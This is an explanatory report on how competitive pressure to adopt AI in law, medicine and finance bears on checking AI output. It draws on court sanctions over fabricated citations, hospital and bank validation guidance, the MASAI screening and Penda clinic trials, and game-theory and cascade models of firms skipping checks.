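# Competitive pressure to adopt AI in law, medicine and finance, and its effect on checking

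## What it means to adopt AI before it can be checked

Competitive pressure to adopt artificial intelligence (AI) is the push on a firm to use AI because its rivals already do, or because it expects them to. In law, medicine and finance, this pressure conflicts with an older duty to check work. Clients, patients and depositors mostly cannot judge the work they rely on, so each profession has built routines for catching mistakes before they do harm. Generative AI, which writes text or code on request, makes mistakes harder to catch because its errors look much like its correct work. For example, a legal brief may cite a nonexistent case in the correct format.

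Checking means the routine steps a firm takes to find errors in AI output before relying on it, and to watch for them afterwards. A firm adopts AI before it can check it when it uses the output in work that other people depend on before those steps are fully in place. People disagree about whether competition makes this common and how much harm follows, and some of the confusion comes from the word "adopt".

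### Three levels of adoption

A lawyer who pastes an awkward email into a chatbot and asks for a better one has adopted AI, possibly without anyone else at the firm knowing. A firm adopts AI more formally when it chooses a tool, pays for it and tells staff they may use it. Adoption is deepest when the tool is part of routine work and nobody decides case by case whether to use it. Examples are an ambient scribe (software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note) that runs in every consultation and a credit model that scores every loan application.

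Checking differs with the level of adoption. When a professional uses a chatbot alone, that person is usually the only one who can catch an error. A firm that buys a tool can test it before using it. Once the tool is part of the routine, the same error can recur in thousands of files, and reading outputs one at a time is a poor way to notice the pattern.

Most organisations seem to have bought AI but not yet fully built it into their work. *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations* (Yalcinkaya and Bidwell, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 88% of organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function, though most were still running pilots. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, similarly reports that 57% of the firms that use AI in a nationally representative sample have it in three or fewer functions.

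Surveys that count different levels produce very different adoption rates. For example, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys of the United States at the end of 2025.

| What the survey counts | Who answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in any business function | Firms | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | Individuals | 41% |
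| Workers whose employer uses large language models, the software behind chatbots | Senior executives | 54% |
| Workers whose employer uses AI of any kind | Senior executives | 78% |

All four figures can be right at once. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms and employ about 27% of the workforce, while firms with 250 or more make up less than 1% of firms and employ 56%. The largest firms are also the most likely to adopt AI. In a town with 99 firms of ten people and one firm of 990, if only the large firm buys an AI tool and half its staff use it, then 1% of firms have adopted AI, 25% of workers use it, and 50% of workers have an employer that has adopted it.

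Measured adoption also depends on how the survey question is worded. Until the autumn of 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it began asking about "any of its business functions", and the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump entirely to the new question, not to a sudden increase in adoption. It suggests that even the new question may miss a good deal of AI use, since the relationship between narrow and broad use in Europe would imply an American rate of about 34%.

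According to LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026), 69% of respondents to a survey by the software company 8am used generative AI for work, while 46% said their firm had implemented general-purpose tools. 8am infers that many lawyers use the tools without their firm's approval. Some surely do, but 45% of the respondents were in solo practice, where the lawyer is more or less the firm, so part of the gap probably reflects how respondents interpreted "the firm has implemented".

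### The ordinary checks, and who pays when they fail

In American federal civil courts, the basic check on a lawyer's work is the lawyer's signature, which Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires on every filing. *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (Richmond, 2025) explains that the signature certifies that the lawyer has made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims. The lawyer cannot hand this duty to a colleague or a chatbot. A judge who finds a violation may impose a fine, make the lawyer pay the other side's fees, or dismiss the case.

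A lawyer can easily check a citation by looking up the case and reading it, so failures to do so are hard to excuse. In February 2026 Katherine Polk Failla, a federal judge in New York, entered a default judgment against the client of a lawyer who had filed a motion containing citations, cases and quotations invented by AI. The client lost without a trial. When ordered to explain himself, the lawyer had used AI to draft the explanation, which contained another faulty citation, and had then offered a further brief citing another case that did not exist. He had access to the standard legal databases and said he had been short of time. The judge relied on an old rule that a party is responsible for what its lawyer does. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) notes that the client's likely remedy is to sue the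 lawyer for malpractice. Opponents also spent hours looking for the nonexistent cases. In what appears to be the same case, Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had found the problem. She called ending a case this way an extraordinary step, and most lawyers who file a bad citation will face much lighter penalties.

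Checking an AI tool is harder for a hospital, because a tool that works well at one hospital may work less well at another with different patients and record-keeping. The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a clinician-led group that includes industry, advise each hospital to test a tool on its own patients and records before use, then keep monitoring its accuracy, errors and results for different groups of patients. In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) doubt that many hospitals can do this. Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and a small hospital is more likely to buy a finished product and trust the seller's assurances. Even among hospitals that already use AI, they report, 61% had tested for accuracy on their own data and only 44% for bias. The advice is voluntary,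 since the Joint Commission has not made it a condition of accreditation.

If the check fails, the patient bears the injury, and it is unsettled who compensates them. Palmieri and colleagues expect that a doctor could cite the guidance to shift the blame onto the hospital, while a court might be more lenient with a hospital that lacked the money to comply. They also ask why thousands of hospitals should each repeat the same test. State agencies license doctors, so hospitals don't examine every doctor's competence from scratch, but no agency does that job for AI.

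Banks have the most formal check of the three. In banking, a model is a statistical method that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Validation is testing by people who did not build the model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other bank regulators, calls for reviewers with the expertise to criticise the model, "sufficient independence" to stay objective, and enough standing to get it changed. Validation generally comes before first use, but the regulators allow exceptions for circumstances such as "an urgent business need". The bank should then limit the model's use or monitor it more closely until the review is complete. The regulators do not say how long the review may take, or whether a rival's launch would count as urgent.

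The guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that departs from it will not draw supervisory criticism for that alone. The law firm Orrick notes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that the guidance puts less weight on separating reviewers from developers than the 2011 version did. The guidance also excludes generative AI, on the ground that the technology is new and changing fast, so each bank must decide for itself how to govern the tools it is under most pressure to buy.

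Regulators define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". When validation fails, the bank is usually the first to lose money, though a customer wrongly refused a loan is harmed too. Banks therefore have a stronger reason to check AI than law firms or hospitals do. A law firm keeps the hours it saves with AI, while an error may lose its client the case. Malpractice suits and sanctions shift some of that loss to the firm, but slowly and only when someone finds the error.

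### Where the pressure comes from

Rivals are the obvious source of pressure to adopt AI, but some firms feel it more than others. In the 8am survey, 39% of respondents felt no pressure to keep up with competitors' use of AI and another 29% felt very little. Among firms with 21 or more lawyers, only 17% felt none.

Law firms face less pressure from clients over AI than discussion of it suggests. Only 6% of respondents said clients were asking for price cuts linked to AI, and the North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* concludes that firms have room to set their own approach.

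Pressure to adopt AI can come from staff. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), based on interviews in critical infrastructure, reports that employees brought in their own tools because approval, budgets and planning cycles were slow. One interviewee said that a company-approved tool "is going to cost money and that's the issue here". Critical infrastructure differs from legal work, but the same thing could easily happen in a law office. An employer may then buy a tool simply to regain some control over what its staff already do.

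Investors want evidence that companies are adopting AI. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) describes firms that respond by claiming AI capabilities they may not have, so measures based on what companies tell shareholders need to be read with care. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) uses such a measure, scoring large American companies on their annual reports. For 2025, it gives 11% of them the top score and finds no mention of AI adoption in the reports of 18%.

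Software sellers have an interest in making delay look dangerous, and they produce many of the surveys from which firms learn what their rivals are doing. 8am, a seller whose survey found few clients asking for change, tells law firms that "decisive action is needed", though the action it recommends includes training and written policies as well as buying software.

### Late adopters, cascades and the S-shaped curve

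Sellers warn of laggard cost, which is what a firm loses by adopting a technology later than its rivals. It might lose clients to a cheaper competitor, or staff who want better tools. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) makes a strong theoretical version of the claim, in which firms that delay face a growing cost disadvantage rather than a temporary gap. Its mathematics assumes that the cost of AI, including an allowance for its errors, never rises, that the cost of human work stays fixed, and that switching costs almost nothing. But if switching is nearly free, a late firm can also switch, and its losses stop growing on the day it does.

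An adoption cascade is a run of adoptions in which each firm acts mainly because others already have. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026) simulates a network of firms that adopt once enough of their better-performing neighbours have. In the simulation, a few eager, well-connected firms can trigger adoption across the whole network. A rival's success is evidence in favour of copying it. But outsiders can see that a rival has bought a tool far more easily than they can see whether it tested the tool, so copying spreads the purchase more reliably than the checking.

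With or without a cascade, the share of people using a technology tends to follow an S-shaped curve over time. It rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off when few non-users remain. The simplest formula for this is dA/dt = rA(1 − A), where A is the share that has adopted and r sets the speed. New adoptions depend on both how many users there are to learn from and how many non-users are left to persuade. A(1 − A) is 0.09 when 10% have adopted and 0.25 when 50% have, so the technology spreads almost three times as fast at the midpoint. The sociologist Everett Rogers, who popularised the curve in the 1960s, called the 13.5% who follow the first few innovators "early adopters" and the last 16% "laggards". In everyday use, early adopters are those who adopt before the steep part of the curve, and late adopters are those who adopt after it.

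While adoption is still rising, nobody can be confident of their position on the curve, because nobody knows where it will level off. Their apparent position also depends on whether firms or individuals are counted. TechInformed, citing a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, reports that just over 21% of American firms used AI in the second quarter of 2026, which is well below the midpoint if nearly all firms eventually adopt it. In the 8am survey, 69% of individual lawyers used it, which is past the midpoint. A law firm that has bought no AI tools can therefore look late compared with the lawyers in that survey and ordinary compared with American businesses in general.

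### Three views of the pressure

People who urge firms to adopt AI quickly argue that its gains are large and grow with experience, so a firm that waits for complete checks loses more than it would have lost through errors. Others argue that competition weakens checking because firms fear their rivals' head start and use AI before they can find its mistakes, leaving clients, patients and the public to bear much of the loss. Defenders of waiting answer that a careful firm loses little by adopting late and gains what economists call the option value of waiting, the benefit of delaying a costly choice until it knows more.

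These views differ on several questions of fact. One is whether firms adopt AI because their rivals do, or would have bought the same tools at about the same time anyway. If rivals have little influence, competition can hardly be what weakens the checks. Another is how much firms lose by adopting late, and for how long. Both the advice to hurry and the advice to wait depend on the answer. A third is whether firms under pressure check less, and whether the errors they miss do serious harm or mostly cause embarrassment. The hardest to settle is whether a profession can adopt AI first and build its checks before the damage is large.

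## The case for adopting quickly

Some of those who urge professionals to use AI soon have no software to sell, including one of England's most senior judges, doctors who work in global health, and the British government. They argue that waiting also does harm, and that this harm is harder to see. A court keeps a record when a lawyer files a fabricated citation, but when a radiologist misses a tumour that an available tool would have flagged, nobody counts the miss as harm caused by waiting.

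### Patients and clients who would have been better served

The best clinical evidence comes from breast screening. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could safely take over some of that work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones.

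Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, which reported the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. They are often aggressive, so a good screening programme has few of them.

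| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Radiologists in the AI group also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

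Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a margin of uncertainty from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI support met that standard. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) presents the 12% fall as a benefit, but it could easily be chance. The share of cancers found at screening was also larger with AI support, and that difference is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.031).

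Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer turned up afterwards. Many of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, and the purpose of screening is to find them sooner. But some may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm. Finding such cancers is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to needless treatment. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra tumours were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is only moderate evidence, because overdiagnosed tumours are often small too.

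If the benefit is real, delaying adoption means finding fewer cancers. At the trial's rates, a programme that screens 100,000 women would find about 140 more cancers with AI support than without it.

The case for speed is more urgent where doctors are scarce. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI language model to read the officer's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice, and red for a warning that the officer must acknowledge. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinical officer who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. A specialist confirmed a congenital defect, and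 the officer said she would have sent him home on any other day.

Penda tested the tool across 39,849 visits, comparing clinicians who had it with clinicians who did not (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. According to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*, people in global development saw the result as a turning point.

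A second trial, which measured patient outcomes, was less encouraging. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI.

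An expert panel judged the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans to be better. Failures were so rare that one co-author estimated a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The tool cost four cents a patient, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. A clinic could reasonably adopt such a cheap tool on this evidence, but nobody has yet shown that it makes patients healthier.

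In law, the argument for adopting AI quickly is about people who cannot afford a lawyer. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, is probably its most prominent advocate outside the software industry. Vos (2026), in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, says that almost every litigant now consults a chatbot before a lawyer. His colleagues find that documents from people who represent themselves are generally better than they used to be. This is judges' impression rather than a measurement, and because the gain comes from litigants' own use of AI, it doesn't show what clients lose when a law firm waits to adopt it.

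### Whether the trials support haste

Both trials tested tools that had passed earlier checks. The developers of the MASAI software had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries before the trial. The researchers then published an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women to check that radiologists using AI were not finding fewer cancers. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says hospitals should introduce AI "cautiously, using tested AI tools", and keep monitoring it.

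Still, nearly five years passed between the first woman's enrolment and the final results. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in screening. A region that started after the interim analysis took a modest risk and, so far, appears to have chosen well. Waiting for complete evidence would also have been a problem because the software changed in the meantime. MASAI tested version 1.7 of the software, Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares it with version 2.1, which gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, against 87.1% for the older version. The newer version looks better, but the top score decided which images got a second reader in MASAI, so a hospital that upgrades is no longer using exactly the arrangement the trial tested. Hospitals can't wait for a new five-year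 trial of every version, so they have good reason to start on partial evidence and equally good reason to monitor the results afterwards.

Penda moved much faster. It introduced the first version of AI Consult in February 2024 and had finished enrolling patients in the randomised trial by July 2025. But it had kept electronic records since 2017 and had a team that reviewed the quality of care. A clinic without such records or a review team could buy the same software in a day and would have little idea whether it worked.

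The two tools also leave more of the work to people than many AI products do. AI Consult comments on a decision that a clinician is already making, and at least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI. When a chatbot drafts a legal brief, a person has to find the mistakes afterward, so good results from Penda or Sweden are weak evidence that this arrangement is safe.

### Learning by use

A firm can test a tool thoroughly and still miss faults that appear only in daily work. At Penda, AI Consult slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, so its advice arrived too late to help. Staff had not discovered this in testing before launch, but found it by watching clinicians work at every clinic. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds. Clinicians also reported that the tool called for tests the clinics did not offer.

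The benefits grew as Penda fixed these problems. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In the following seven weeks, they made 12.7% fewer. The share of their visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests they were learning to avoid the mistakes it flagged.

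Use alone does not explain the improvement. During the first month, clinicians ignored many red warnings, and Penda responded with coaching and told each clinician how they ranked against colleagues. Penda could see the problem because it had given the tool to only half its clinicians. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the warnings it would have given. A firm that gives a new tool to everyone on the same day has no such comparison group and may not learn much from the experience.

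Learning by use works best when an error appears soon, happens often, and is easy to trace to the tool. Slow software meets all three conditions, but harmful advice may not, especially if it is rare. Before it developed the second version, Penda reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases from the first and found no harmful advice in the 99 that had enough documentation to assess. When a sample of n cases contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 3% here. In the later trial, experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings and rated 1.1% of them unsafe and another 3.1% somewhat unsafe. The reviews covered different versions and kinds of case, so the figures don't contradict each other. But if 1.1% of a tool's advice is unsafe, a random sample of 99 will contain no unsafe advice about a third of the time.

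Some errors take years to appear. An interval cancer can emerge up to two years after the screening that missed it, and the radiologist may never hear about it. A bank finds out how good a credit model is when borrowers default, perhaps not until the next recession. A badly drafted contract may cause no trouble until the parties have a dispute. In such cases a firm can use a tool on thousands of files and become more confident in it without any new evidence that it works.

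Sánchez describes two medical examples. Outside researchers tested a model that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and found that it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. Routine use had not exposed this weakness, because doctors see the alerts a model gives more easily than the cases it misses. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before they began using AI routinely and 22.4% of the time afterward. These figures come from a single before-and-after study, so the cause is uncertain. If doctors did lose skill, a hospital that tracked only its AI-assisted results would not notice.

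### A professional duty to keep up

Lawyers also have an ethical reason to take AI seriously. In 2012 the American Bar Association amended comment 8 to its Model Rule 1.1 on competence. The comment now tells lawyers to keep up with changes in practice, including "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". According to LawNext's *40 States, D.C. and P.R. Have Adopted the Duty of Technology Competence*, most American lawyers now work under some form of this duty. It requires them to understand technology but not to buy it, so a lawyer can comply by studying a tool and deciding against it. Using a tool without knowing how it fails violates the duty.

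Legal Futures' *It will soon be negligent not to use AI* reports a prediction by Vos that professionals will soon face liability for failing to use generative AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that he chairs, published a legal statement on liability for AI harms under English law. It accepts that a professional may be negligent for not using AI if a reasonable colleague of similar rank and specialism would have used it. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists the taskforce's examples, which include a radiologist who fails to use an affordable and extremely effective system for finding tumours, and an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for fraud among more transactions than people could review. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that the statement does not bind courts but expects it to influence judges.

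These examples assume that the tool works. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, the taskforce also thinks that professionals are likely to be negligent if they don't oversee AI output, and it gives using a new system without proper investigation as an example of carelessness. A lawyer who rushes to adopt AI to avoid a claim for not using it could therefore face a claim for using it carelessly.

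Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* explains that English courts generally accept a professional's conduct if a responsible body of colleagues would have done the same and their view stands up to logical analysis. The duty to use a tool therefore arises mostly after respected professionals have adopted it. This gives the first firms little reason to hurry, but it puts legal pressure on the rest once many firms have adopted the tool. The requirement of logic offers some protection, because a judge need not accept a common practice that nobody had good reason to trust.

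### Falling behind for good

The most ambitious argument for speed is that slow firms, or whole countries, may never catch up. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) calls wider use of AI "a strategic imperative" for growth and competitiveness, and says firms should adopt it "responsibly and at pace". It does not claim that slow adopters will stay behind.

The government's account of financial advice suggests how a lasting loss could happen. Only about 9% of British adults receive regulated advice, while about 26% trust general-purpose chatbots for advice about money. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice has no right to compensation under the rules that protect a bank's customers. If banks hold back, many customers will use AI anyway, with less protection. A late bank can buy the same software as its rivals but may find it harder to win back customers who have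 changed their habits. This risk is plausible, but the government gives no figures for how many customers have left. Its main remedy is a review of the rules for chatbots, which would help even if banks moved no faster.

Several of the government's other proposals would make checking easier. Independent assessors would test AI suppliers once on behalf of many firms, which would reduce the kind of duplicated work that Palmieri and colleagues criticise in hospitals. Firms would also share their AI errors and near misses anonymously. Both schemes would be voluntary and have medium priority. The government gives high priority to clearer guidance, staff training, and assessing whether the largest AI and cloud suppliers need direct oversight.

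Vos fears a similar loss in law. He thinks a justice system that ignores how people now live could become irrelevant to them, and he wants lawyers to lead the change so that they can set limits on AI before its economic advantages determine how it is used. His first rule is that a person must check everything AI produces, but he doubts the rule will hold in court. If a judge has 1,000 machine-recommended decisions to review, he predicts, "economic and time pressures will inevitably lead to judicial approval". Law firms are just as short of time and, unlike judges, must compete for clients.

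## The case that competition wears down checking

People who think competition wears down checking expect firms to give way much as Vos expects judges to, but for a different reason. They think a firm may drop checks it knows are worth the money because it expects to lose business otherwise to a rival that has already dropped its own.

Writers on the dangers of advanced AI make some of the boldest versions of this claim. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues, argues that companies with rigorous safety procedures "will be slower and risk being out-competed", and that competition will probably push even companies that want to be careful to keep pace. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks compares markets to evolution. Firms copy successful businesses and unsuccessful ones disappear, so if relying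 heavily on AI brings success, the practice will spread even if nobody thinks it wise.

Hendrycks writes mainly about companies that build AI, while Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the claim about firms that use it. They expect AI to make investment and supply-chain decisions better and faster than people, and think companies with strict human oversight would then fall behind rivals "willing to cede substantial control to AI systems". Their larger worry is that people will gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state.

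If AI becomes better than the people who check it, dropping the check may be sensible. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) suggests that company directors could meet their legal duties without extra human verification once a tool outperforms human tax specialists. Human oversight would last only as long as people remained competitive at monitoring. A fall in checking is therefore a worry only when firms drop checks that still catch costly errors. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios like Kulveit's, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, a firm that had kept its reviewers would still catch errors that its rivals missed.

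Hendrycks and his colleagues cite industrial disasters as evidence. In the 1960s Ford faced growing competition from imported cars and planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months. Its petrol tank sat near the rear bumper, where it could explode in a collision, and people died. Boeing, hurrying to match Airbus, did too little testing and pilot training on a new stabilising system, and two crashes killed 346 people. A pesticide company in Bhopal, India, cut maintenance and training as its profits fell, and a gas leak in 1984 killed thousands. These cases show that commercial pressure can weaken checks, but not how often it does. The paper includes them because they ended badly, and it leaves out firms such as Airbus that faced the same competition.

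A broader but less directly relevant survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), questioned 272 experts in three rounds, showing them one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. "Competitive dynamics" tied for the highest severity among 24 risks, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if governments and companies carry on as they are. With practical precautions, they put the chance at about 7%.

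But the survey defines competitive dynamics as a race among AI developers or states, so we can learn little from it about law firms or hospitals. The listed risk closest to a firm trusting AI too much, "overreliance and unsafe use", ranked 20th for severity, although it was the eighth most common choice when experts named their three biggest worries. The panel consisted of AI risk specialists, some of whom had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

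### A game with two firms

A simple game shows when the argument works. Suppose two firms do the same kind of work and each earns 10. Checking AI output costs c = 3. A firm that skips checking can work faster or charge less, so it takes g = 4 of business from a rival that checks. Its errors also cost it L = 5 on average, in refunds, lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

If both firms check, each earns 10 − 3 = 7. If only one skips checking, it earns 10 + 4 − 5 = 9 and its rival earns 10 − 3 − 4 = 3. If both skip, neither takes business from the other, and each earns 10 − 5 = 5. The table lists firm A's earnings first.

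| | Firm B checks | Firm B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A checks** | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |
| **Firm A skips** | 9, 3 | 5, 5 |

Whatever firm B does, firm A earns more by skipping checks. It earns 9 instead of 7 if B checks, and 5 instead of 3 if B skips. Firm B faces the same choice, so both skip and earn 5 each, although they would have earned 7 each if both had checked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

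If its rival checks, a firm earns 10 + g − L by skipping and 10 − c by checking, so skipping is more profitable when L < c + g. The condition is the same if the rival skips, because the firm then earns 10 − L by skipping and 10 − c − g by checking. When both skip, each earns 10 − L instead of the 10 − c it would earn if both checked, so both are worse off if L > c. Competition therefore leads both firms to skip checking and end up worse off only when L is between c and c + g, which here means between 3 and 7.

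If errors cost the firm more, so that L = 8, a firm that skips checking earns 6 instead of 7 when its rival checks, and 2 instead of 3 when its rival also skips, so both firms check. If L = 2, both skip and earn 8 each, which is more than the 7 they would each earn if both checked. A firm with no rivals would also skip. Competition raises the loss needed to make checking worthwhile from 3 to 7, so it changes the outcome only when L is between those values.

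The value of g matters just as much. It is positive if clients notice price and speed but can't tell whether anyone checked the work, as is often true in law, medicine and finance. If clients could see which firm checked and preferred it, a firm that skipped checking would lose business, making g negative. With g = −2, checking would be worthwhile whenever errors cost the firm more than 1.

Real firms also compete year after year, so each could keep checking for as long as its rival does. A firm that broke this understanding would earn 9 instead of 7 in the first year, then 5 instead of 7 in every later year. It would lose overall if it values next year's earnings at more than half of this year's. But the understanding works only if each firm can see whether the other checks, which is hard. A professional rule can achieve the same result more openly. With L = 5, an average penalty of just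 over 2 for skipping is enough to make both firms check.

### When clients bear the loss

In the game so far, firms bear all the harm from their own errors, but in practice clients and patients often bear most of it. Suppose that skipping the check causes harm worth 16 on average, of which the firm bears 5 and its clients bear 11. The firm's decision doesn't change, because it depends only on the 5. When both firms skip, each loses 2 compared with both checking, and each firm's clients lose 11.

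On these assumptions, a firm with no rivals would check if the law made it pay more than 3/16 of the harm (about 19%), while a firm with a rival would check only if it paid more than 7/16 (about 44%). Competition therefore more than doubles the share of the harm that courts and regulators must make a firm pay to get it to check.

If the firm bears only 2 of the 16, both firms are content to skip checking and neither has a reason to want an agreement. Clients would then need protection even from a firm that faced no competition. Saeri and colleagues describe a similar gap among AI developers. A developer that slows down for safety bears the loss itself, while most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. Their experts judged AI users and the public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, and held developers and governments mainly responsible for preventing them.

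A firm also has to estimate L before any errors have come to light. A bank can easily underestimate the loss from a poor credit model, especially if its managers' bonuses depend on this year's profit.

### Copying other firms

A firm that can't estimate a tool's value may copy what other firms have done. This can be reasonable, since they may know something it doesn't. But if each firm copies those before it, the whole profession may be relying on what one or two firms knew.

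Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out how this happens. In their simplest model, firms decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each firm has a private signal that is right with probability p, such as the result of its own test of an AI tool. It sees what earlier firms chose but not what their tests found. A firm that thinks adopting and not adopting are equally good tosses a coin.

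The first firm follows its own test result. If it adopts and the second firm also gets a good result, the second adopts too. If the second firm gets a bad result, the two results cancel out and it tosses a coin. Suppose both adopt. The third firm knows that the first got a good result and that the second probably did, so it adopts even if its own result is bad. Its choice reveals nothing about its result, so the fourth firm and every firm after it are in the same position. This is an informational cascade, in which people rationally ignore their own evidence and copy those who acted before them.

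Suppose that tests are right 70% of the time and the tool is good. After two firms, the chance of a cascade towards the right choice is 0.7² + ½(0.7 × 0.3) = 59.5%. The chance of a cascade towards the wrong one is 0.3² + ½(0.3 × 0.7) = 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases the two firms have made opposite choices, and the process starts again with the next pair. In the long run, the wrong cascade therefore happens with probability 0.195 / (1 − 0.21), or 24.7%. This agrees with the general formula in the paper, which for a long line of firms is

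(p − 2)(p − 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)] = 0.39 / 1.58 = 24.7%.

The same formula gives the risk for other levels of accuracy.

| How often a test is right | Chance that a firm relying on its own test is wrong | Chance that a cascade is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 36.8% |
| 70% | 30% | 24.7% |
| 80% | 20% | 14.3% |
| 90% | 10% | 6.0% |

In that case, a profession of thousands of firms is only slightly more reliable than one firm with one test. If 101 firms, each 70% accurate, instead shared their results and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

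Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, reached a similar conclusion independently. In his example, 100 people choose between two neighbouring restaurants, and general opinion slightly favours A. Ninety-nine have private information that B is better, but the one whose information favours A chooses first. The second person's information cancels out the first's, so she goes by general opinion and picks A, and everyone after her also picks A, the worse restaurant. If she had followed her own information, the third person would have learned from her choice. Banerjee shows that a group may do better if its first few members have to choose without seeing one another's choices.

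These models are mainly about adoption, but they have direct implications for checking. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that if people had to pay for their information, they would buy it only until a cascade began. A law firm that will buy a tool whatever its own trial finds has no reason to pay for the trial. It might still test the tool to learn where it fails, but the model leaves out that purpose.

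In the model, a cascade is just as likely to lead a profession to reject a good tool as to adopt a bad one, so cascades don't always push firms to adopt too soon. Firms also differ more than they do in the model. Bikhchandani and colleagues expect cascades to start later and less often when a choice is worth different amounts to different people, because others' decisions then reveal less. But people who can't see those differences may copy someone whose needs are unlike their own, as a small rural hospital might if it followed a large teaching hospital. Real firms can also talk to each other and wait, whereas in the model they decide in a fixed order.

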